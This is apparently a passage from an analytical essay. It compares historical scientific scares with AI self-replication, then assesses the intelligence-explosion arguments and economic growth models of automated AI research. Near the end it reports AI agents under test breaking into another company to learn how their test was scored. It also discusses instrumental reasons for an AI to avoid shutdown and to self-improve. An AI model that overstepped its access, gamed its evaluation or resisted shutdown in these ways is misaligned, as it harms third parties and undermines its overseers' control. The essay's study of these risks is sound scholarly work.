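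Kent objected that these limits were not small for an event that would kill everyone. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing them all amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. Dar's group had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit rises with running time and reaches 100 per cent after 500 million years, so it can't show that such a long run is safe. Busza's group first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such remarks and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

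He did not show that the collider was dangerous. The Moon's survival sets only an upper limit on the risk, which could be far lower or zero. He objected that physicists who wanted the experiment to go ahead had decided for themselves, after the fact, how much risk was acceptable. He proposed that people agree on a threshold in advance and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. He argued, by comparison with the rules on radiation, that the threshold should be no higher than one in a million billion per year. A threshold that low is hard to defend in practice, given how often safety arguments contain mistakes.

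The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. A particle created when a cosmic ray strikes the Moon moves fast and might pass straight through, whereas one created in a head-on collision inside a machine can be almost at rest. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap for another imagined danger, tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They assumed, against accepted theory, that such black holes would not evaporate, and looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. In every version of the theory in which a black hole could harm the Earth before the Sun dies, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

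This answer was much better than the ones Kent had criticized, because it started from the critics' assumptions and worked out what we would see if they were true. A CERN employee co-wrote it, so it did not meet Kent's demand for experts with no stake, but anyone with the training could check the calculation. Both colliders ran, and the caution led to little more than some calculations and a few failed lawsuits.

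### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing what is called recombinant DNA. They could not calculate whether a bacterium with foreign genes would be dangerous. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that an escaped strain might spread cancer.

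In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply by itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that their concern was about potential risk, since there was very little experimental data.

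The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside it. This put the burden of proof on the experimenters, but they could meet it. According to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, critics complained that scientists were deciding a question of public safety without the public. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar plan into rules for its grant holders.

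Researchers then tested the hazard directly. At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led an experiment with polyoma, a virus that infects mice even in very small doses. In a high-security laboratory, their team put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would catch the virus. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Other microbiologists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak for added genes to turn it into an epidemic germ. Sceptics replied, fairly, that testing one virus in one animal could not show that every combination of genes was safe. NIH relaxed the rules substantially in 1979 and again over the next few years, and researchers now do most such work in ordinary laboratories.

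The rules did hinder some research. Stephen Hall recounts in his history *Invisible Frontiers* that in 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its work to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England because the American rules were so strict. The experiment failed because of contamination. A rival team in California won the race using artificially made DNA, which the rules treated more leniently. Human insulin from bacteria reached patients in 1982, so any delay was probably months or a few years.

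The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same decade, the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to develop them. The mouse experiments provided good evidence about accidents with weakened bacteria but no evidence about what a government might do on purpose.

### Grey goo

The closest parallel to AI self-replication is the assembler, a machine that nobody has ever built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers as devices smaller than a cell that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. They might get loose and turn living matter into copies of themselves, a scenario people came to call grey goo.

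*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's calculation of how fast replicators could multiply. Drexler assumed a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also builds copies, the total doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches about 69 billion, compared with 36 copies if only the original machine builds them. Drexler calculated that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

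The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no copy runs short of material or energy, or breaks. Drexler knew this. His replicators float in a bottle of chemicals, and he added that the bottle would run dry long before they outweighed anything large. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes a design that works only in a special chemical bath. Grey goo would need a machine that could copy itself outdoors from whatever it found, which is far harder to build than one supplied with prepared ingredients. The computer scientist Nick Szabo suggests in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that there may always be a trade-off between how general a replicator is and how fast it copies itself. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on other organisms for food, while lichen, which may be the simplest thing in nature that supports itself, grows very slowly.

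An argument that AI copies will keep doubling has the same gap, because a model that installs itself in minutes on a prepared machine may take far longer to find another suitable machine.

In 2000, Freitas published an analysis of how energy limits would constrain grey goo. Every replicator gives off heat. A swarm that grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. A faster one would run hotter, so people could detect it sooner. The analysis replaced the earlier estimate of "in a matter of days" with a rough trade-off between speed and concealment. It didn't rule out the danger, and Freitas called for a moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators.

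In the same year, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a wide audience with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that people should give up some lines of research. The essay contained no new evidence about whether anyone could build an assembler.

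Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that nobody could build an assembler because its "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. In an exchange published in 2003, Drexler replied that his machines would need no such fingers and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. Smalley answered that cells do their chemistry in water, which limits what they can make, and he accused Drexler of frightening children. Neither man could point to an experiment that would settle whether assemblers were possible.

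In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. They focused instead on the possible toxicity of very small particles, for which there was some data. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix also argued that factories could make products atom by atom without free-roaming replicators, since fixed machinery would do the job better. Runaway replicators would then not arise by accident, though someone might still build them deliberately. Drexler had made the accident scenario famous and was now retreating from it, and he said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

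It is hard to tell how much the warning affected research funding. According to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, the United States launched a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme in 2001, while critics warned of a "Pandora's box". Hardly any of the money went to Drexler's own project, molecular manufacturing. Drexler has attributed this partly to officials and scientists wanting to distance themselves from a frightening story. But many chemists thought that assemblers could not work, which would have been reason enough to refuse funding. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and recommended experiments to find out. Twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler that could copy itself outdoors or proved that one is impossible.

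### Mirror life

The large molecules of life have a handedness. DNA is right-handed, and cells build their proteins from left-handed parts. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss such a bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

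In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria. Most had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. In their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the inquiry began partly because the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy suggested it. Open Philanthropy, a funder, also commissioned Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk.

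All the evidence is indirect, because no mirror organism exists. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells inspect, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version should be able to as well. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted the conclusion, predicting in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and not survive well.

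Adamala and her co-authors argued that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also argued that funders should refuse to pay for attempts and that governments should consider monitoring purchases of key ingredients. But they wanted no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

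Many institutions have since agreed at least in part. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its key findings. The Institut Pasteur held an international conference on the subject in Paris in June 2025. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), several American funders ruled out paying for the creation of mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but no major scientific body had imposed one by February 2026. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

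There is more agreement on what to do than on how large the risk is. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that at a September 2025 workshop, one participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it premature to choose measures against it. But even Ellington, the earlier dissenter, suggested at the workshop that making a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, might be a red line.

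Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue for acting before the first mirror organism exists, because it might be too late to contain one afterward. This argument assumes that mirror organisms would be dangerous. Biologists can safely test part of that assumption by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building an organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that such experiments shouldn't be hard. His group's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but he considers the question of immunity still open.

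Researchers have given up little so far by holding back from creating mirror life. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells in 2019, and researchers have scaled back or abandoned that project and similar ones elsewhere. Creating mirror life within a decade would take effort and money on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Think Global Health published an article whose authors knew of no scientist still trying to create it. A ban on mirror ribosomes would mean giving up more, since drug makers could use them to produce mirror proteins.

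### What the comparison supports

None of the four older warnings came true. Sceptics about AI sometimes treat such a record as a success rate for warnings in general, which is a mistake because a list of famous scares is not a random sample. It tends to leave out warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, because people remember them as part of the history of public health rather than as scares. Warnings that people heeded are also easily mistaken for false alarms, because the harm never arrives.

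Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to correct for this in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They checked 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, meaning that governments had regulated something harmless, and judged only four to be false alarms. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that were still open. Their study does not provide a success rate either, because they started from disputed cases, mostly in health and the environment, and had to decide for themselves what counted as a real risk.

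The older warnings are easier to judge when people went on to do the thing that others had feared. Countries exploded nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, physicists ran the colliders, and biologists now splice genes every day under far lighter rules than those of 1976. The worst fears in those three cases were wrong, and the precautions cannot explain why the disasters did not happen. Nobody has built grey goo or mirror bacteria, so the absence of a disaster is not evidence against either fear.

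That leaves only three tests. Even if 63 per cent of such warnings were correct, three in a row would be wrong about one time in 20. The record of warnings about human extinction is also biased, because nobody would be left to report one that came true.

How people resolved each fear is more informative than how many of the warnings proved right. The table lists the methods they used, or could use, alongside the closest equivalent for AI.

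| Case | What could settle it | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Known rates of energy gain and loss | Limits on chips and electricity | People keep adding chips and power, and harm could come well before any physical limit. |
| Colliders | Nature has already run the experiment | Decades of computer worms | Worms did not plan or do research. |
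| Recombinant DNA | A weakened organism in a sealed laboratory | A model told to copy itself on an isolated network | A new model may succeed where the tested one failed. |
| Grey goo | Limits on energy and materials | The number of machines that could run a copy | Owners' habits set the limit, and attackers can adapt to them. |
| Mirror life | Safe tests of single molecules | Tests of separate steps | The parts may behave differently together. |

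The copying claim is more like the fears that people managed to settle. Researchers can build a version of the feared thing in a closed network, as Rowe and Martin did with their bacteria, and measure how often it succeeds. They can also count suitable machines, much as Freitas calculated energy. But the results go out of date because developers release more capable models every few months, whereas nitrogen nuclei react today as they did in 1946. The tests with weakened bacteria also left out deliberate misuse, which matters for AI because a criminal can easily tell a system to spread.

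Nothing comparable is available for the claim that AI could improve itself into catastrophe. The fundamental limits on computing are too remote to rule out a dangerous acceleration, and there is no natural example of AI research done entirely by machines. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up their work now, but if the feedback gets stronger only after full automation, a safe small-scale test may not show it. This reasoning resembles the argument for prevention in the mirror-life case and shares its weakness of assuming a threshold that nobody has observed.

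Restraint in AI would also mean giving up more than it did in biology. Biologists could give up mirror bacteria because the organism offered few benefits that they could not get in other ways. The 1974 pause lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field, much of which depended on public grants. AI companies expect large profits from more capable systems, and a long halt would deprive many people of useful tools. Kent's proposal would require giving up much less. Before a copying test, for instance, a company and its critics could agree on which result would be unacceptable and let someone with no stake in the model run the test.

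## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

Nobody can observe an intelligence explosion in nature or safely stage a small one, so supporters of the idea have mostly argued from general claims about intelligence and design. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) complained that discussion of "the singularity", as the idea was known, had taken place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. He laid out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

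The word "singularity" has since become an industry slogan. Elon Musk said in the summer of 2026, "We are in the Singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The same article notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. Chalmers used the word to mean a process in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, and that has not yet happened without people doing much of the work.

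### Three versions of the argument

Good's passage from 1965 contains four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, producing an intelligence explosion.

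As Chalmers explains the last step, if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than people at design can design something better than itself. But the improvement might be small. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none ever reaches 120.

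Chalmers's own version is more careful about what follows what:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If there is, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow.
4. So there will be AI of that last kind, or superintelligence.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two, and he adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. In a later reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, he counts limited resources as a defeater. These exceptions make the argument easier to defend but less informative, because his conclusion would still be true if a permanent shortage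 of computer chips prevented superintelligence.

He expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He expects AI to pass the human level because people can usually improve a method that works. For the step to superintelligence, he proposes the proportionality thesis: when designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion. If so, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence brings at least a 10 per cent gain in the next generation, and the gains don't shrink as they do in the example above.

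Bostrom's 2014 version starts from a formula:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Intelligence improves at the rate given by the formula.
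2. Once AI does most of the design work, optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence.
3. Recalcitrance stays low, or falls, for a long time.
4. So intelligence explodes.

The formula is true by definition, much as speed is distance divided by time, so whether it predicts an explosion depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. Suppose that optimization power doubles whenever intelligence does. If recalcitrance stays the same, every doubling of intelligence takes equally long. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so intelligence passes every finite level within two years. If recalcitrance doubles instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

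### Thorstad's objections to runaway growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Many things grow fast for a while and then level off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

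Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad accepts that machines may handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, but he argues that they would run out of easy discoveries too.

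The best reply is that rising difficulty doesn't slow progress if research effort rises faster. Under Moore's law, chips kept improving even though each improvement took far more work. That extra work came from people and money outside the chips. In an intelligence explosion, the improved AI would do the extra work, so progress could speed up even though each step was harder than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that several models favourable to an explosion already include diminishing returns. The reply shows that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, but it gives no reason to think that research effort would rise faster than difficulty.

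The reply also assumes that a company can multiply its research effort by running more copies of an AI researcher. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended that assumption in a forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), his paper with Tom Davidson. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that every copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a laboratory that hires more engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that asking a chatbot for ideas five times doesn't make the final ideas five times as good. Extra copies probably help much more when there are many separate experiments to run than when everyone is stuck on the same problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar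 point about the limits of parallel research.

Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit how fast AI can improve itself. If a job takes ten hours and a machine does nine hours of the work instantly, the remaining work still takes an hour, so speeding up that part can never make the whole job more than ten times as fast. An AI might write code in seconds and then wait weeks for a training run to show whether the code helped. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

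Even if bottlenecks limited the speed-up to tenfold, it would still be alarming, because ten years of AI progress in a single year would leave lawmakers and safety researchers very little time. This is a stronger answer to the bottleneck objection than some people's hope that automated engineers would solve the remaining bottlenecks themselves, which assumes that cleverness can remove every delay. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quote that hope at the start.

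Bottlenecks are a serious obstacle to the most extreme scenarios, though. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. A minimum length for training runs would prevent that, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

Thorstad adds that physical and resource limits would slow any path to better AI. Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it harder to keep cool, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms, training methods and data could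 improve AI without new factories.

Together these replies show that growth could go a long way before physics stopped it, but not that it would. A laboratory that improves only its software still has a fixed number of chips for testing ideas, and nobody can work out from general principles how much improvement those chips allow.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. In 1972 the best chips had 3,500 transistors, and in 2022 they had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster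 than exponentially.

The weak point in Thorstad's argument is the choice of units. Chess ratings compress differences in strength, because every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. So Thorstad is right that rapid growth in computing power is no evidence of equally rapid growth in intelligence, but he hasn't shown that intelligence grows slowly in any sense that matters for safety. He invites supporters to propose a measure that grows exponentially, but they would also have to show that a higher score on it brings a matching gain in the ability to design AI.

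### How well Chalmers and Bostrom support their premises

Objections to an explosion would matter less if the arguments for one were strong. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability led to this large difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer.

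The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more technical objection, pointing out that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the example that never reaches 120. Chalmers answers that he defined each step to be at least a certain minimum size. That repairs the logic, but he then needs a reason to think that another step of that size will always be possible, and his reason is the proportionality thesis. He could claim only that the thesis holds for long enough to get well past the human level. But one example from the 1940s is still very little evidence for that, so Thorstad's criticism succeeds.

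Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might stay low because engineers could quickly improve the first computer simulation of a brain, or because an AI could absorb the entire Library of Congress or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad finds all three possibilities plausible but sees no reason to expect more than a burst of progress from them. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that one clever programming insight might be enough, or that AI might progress rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough to apply to its own design. As Thorstad objects, these two suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

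Bostrom argues that recalcitrance could fall as intelligence rises. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, which he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law grew so much that, on the estimate Thorstad cites, each doubling took about eighteen times as much research by 2014. The history of hardware therefore suggests that recalcitrance rises.

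Kirk-Giannini and Davidson draw on measured progress in machine learning instead of the history of hardware. Their approach is more promising because it uses data in place of an assumption about effort.

Thorstad's criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom support, at most, his conclusion that nobody should now have much confidence in an intelligence explosion. His stronger claim, that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", also depends on how improbable an explosion seemed to begin with.

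### A shorter acceleration

Some philosophers have given up the most extreme scenarios and defend a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that those scenarios are highly improbable, but still finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity* similarly separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and considers the weak version nearly as worrying.

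Suppose a laboratory automates its research and makes five years' progress in six months, after which the easy ideas run out and progress returns to its old pace. This would not be an explosion in Good's sense. But a model that could barely find flaws in software might become able to break into most company networks before anyone has updated the defences. Most of Thorstad's objections do little to rule out a burst like this. He says himself that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

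The smaller claim is easier to believe, but catastrophe follows from it less directly. In Bostrom's account, superintelligence arrives so fast that one project gains control of the world before anyone can compete with it. A slower or shorter acceleration gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. Less powerful systems would also have to cause harm by ordinary means, such as hacking, money, persuasion and access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one from such means needs to explain in detail how it would happen.

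He adds that a distant threat might be better left to later generations, who will know more and have more money. That argument was stronger when he wrote it. Axios reports that Anthropic now says it could soon automate nearly all of its AI research and engineering. The company has an interest in saying so, but the possibility is no longer obviously remote.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

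Every version of the argument depends on the assumption that a machine can have more or less intelligence. Chalmers openly assumes a measure that gives any system an intelligence value. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so a huge increase in it would matter. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the different abilities rise together.

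Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and Chalmers notes that either could happen without the other. A program that thinks exactly like a competent engineer but a thousand times as fast would do nearly three years' work in a day, without having any ideas the engineer couldn't have had. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument was about speed. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines running on the faster computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on.

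Supporters can avoid most of this trouble by talking about the ability to do AI research instead of "intelligence". A loop in which better AI researchers build better AI researchers makes sense whether or not general intelligence exists. But the conclusion then covers only AI research. To predict that the same system would also be far better than people at persuasion or military planning, supporters need evidence that these abilities improve along with research ability.

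The narrower version also answers one of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes, that supporters have no good reason to treat the human level as a critical threshold. That level matters for AI research because AI can replace human researchers only when it is about as good as they are. But an AI may reach that level in programming long before it does in choosing which experiments to run, so the threshold is likely to be blurred.

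The argument requires only that any limit on intelligence be far above the human level. How much such intelligence would achieve depends on the task. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses. Weather forecasts a month ahead are limited by missing measurements as well as by the forecaster's skill. There may be far more room to outperform humans in fields such as mathematics or finding flaws in software, where most of the work is thinking.

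### From great intelligence to catastrophe

A very intelligent system would be dangerous only if it, or someone using it, did dangerous things. Bostrom gives two reasons to worry about the system's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* counts self-improvement among these steps, which would give a system a reason to start improving itself without being told to. Both theses are plausible as claims about what is possible, but they don't establish which goals training produces, or whether a system would act on such a reason when it also had reasons to obey its operators.

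Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that believers in AI catastrophe assume three things they ought to prove: that machine intelligence can become fully general, that machines will have human-like motives such as a desire to survive, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power.

The charge about motives is the easiest to answer. A chess program protects its queen without feeling fear, because losing the queen makes it less likely to win. Instrumental convergence applies the same reasoning to shutdown, so it doesn't depend on human feelings. Mueller's criticism does apply to writers who describe an AI as wanting to live. His point about generality is a fair objection to Good, who assumed a machine better than people at everything, but a system extremely good at hacking could do great damage while being mediocre at most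 other things.

His objection about physical power is the strongest. An AI that designed a weapon would still need materials, equipment and usually people to build it. Power stations and data centres need constant maintenance, and an AI that killed everyone who does that work would soon lose its electricity unless it had machines to replace them. Thorstad makes a related complaint about the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to superintelligence. Anyone who predicts human extinction has to do more than call the AI superintelligent and must explain how it would overcome these obstacles.

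AI could do serious harm without being all-powerful or improving itself in a runaway loop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that they stole data and that nobody discovered the incident for several days. The testing organization METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They controlled no robots and didn't need a grand ambition. Similar agents inside a hospital network or a power company could do much more harm. The incident is good evidence against the claim that AI must be all-powerful to be dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI could destroy humanity.

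### What argument alone can establish

Philosophical argument has been most successful at showing that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to use the theory of computation to prove one impossible, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful class. Chalmers replied that a superintelligence needn't belong to a more powerful class. If human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, so are the minds of mice, which means that intelligence can vary as much as it does between a mouse and Einstein within a single class. The theory doesn't imply that humans are the most intelligent members possible.

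Argument can also establish conditional conclusions. For example, AI progress will speed up for as long as each improvement helps research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one. Chalmers and Thorstad could both accept this claim and still disagree about whether the condition will hold.

The philosophical argument can't show how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. Chalmers and Bostrom reason similarly, yet Chalmers allows centuries for the whole process and Bostrom thinks the last part may take only hours. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky used trends in computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned both the date and the method.

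## Growth models of self-improvement and the numbers put into them

Whether AI would speed up research faster than research gets harder is a question about quantities, and economists have tried to answer it with growth models. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives long-run growth. For AI research, the equation is:

Improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

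A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much useful work AI gets from a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort, and is at most one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much improvement. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was Thorstad's central objection. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles, so human research would slow down unless laboratories kept hiring.

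### Letting AI do the research

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that can fully replace its researchers. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so L doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of L gives:

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

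If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent, so each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes six months. All the doubling times add up to about 15 years, at which point A is infinite in the model. If λ is 0.4 instead and nothing else changes, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and A never becomes infinite.

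Nobody knows either exponent to within 0.2, so a small error can reverse the conclusion. It would also be hard to tell the two cases apart from early results, because the first two doublings take 1.93 years in the explosive case and 2.07 years in the other, a difference of about seven weeks. But a thousandfold gain takes about 7.5 years in the explosive case and 14 in the other.

Whether growth is explosive therefore doesn't determine how soon large gains arrive. The length of the first doubling depends on how much labour AI adds when it takes over the work. If it adds a hundred times as much as the laboratory had before, growth with λ = 0.4 starts out more than six times as fast, and the thousandfold gain takes a little over two years. This initial increase in labour matters at least as much to the time available to respond as whether the curve eventually reaches infinity.

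Toby Ord, in his paper for Forethought, adds that A in this model measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers need only the ratio λ/β to find out whether λ exceeds β. The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and growth accelerates only if the ratio is above one. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 20 per cent a year while effort grows by 10 per cent, the ratio is about two.

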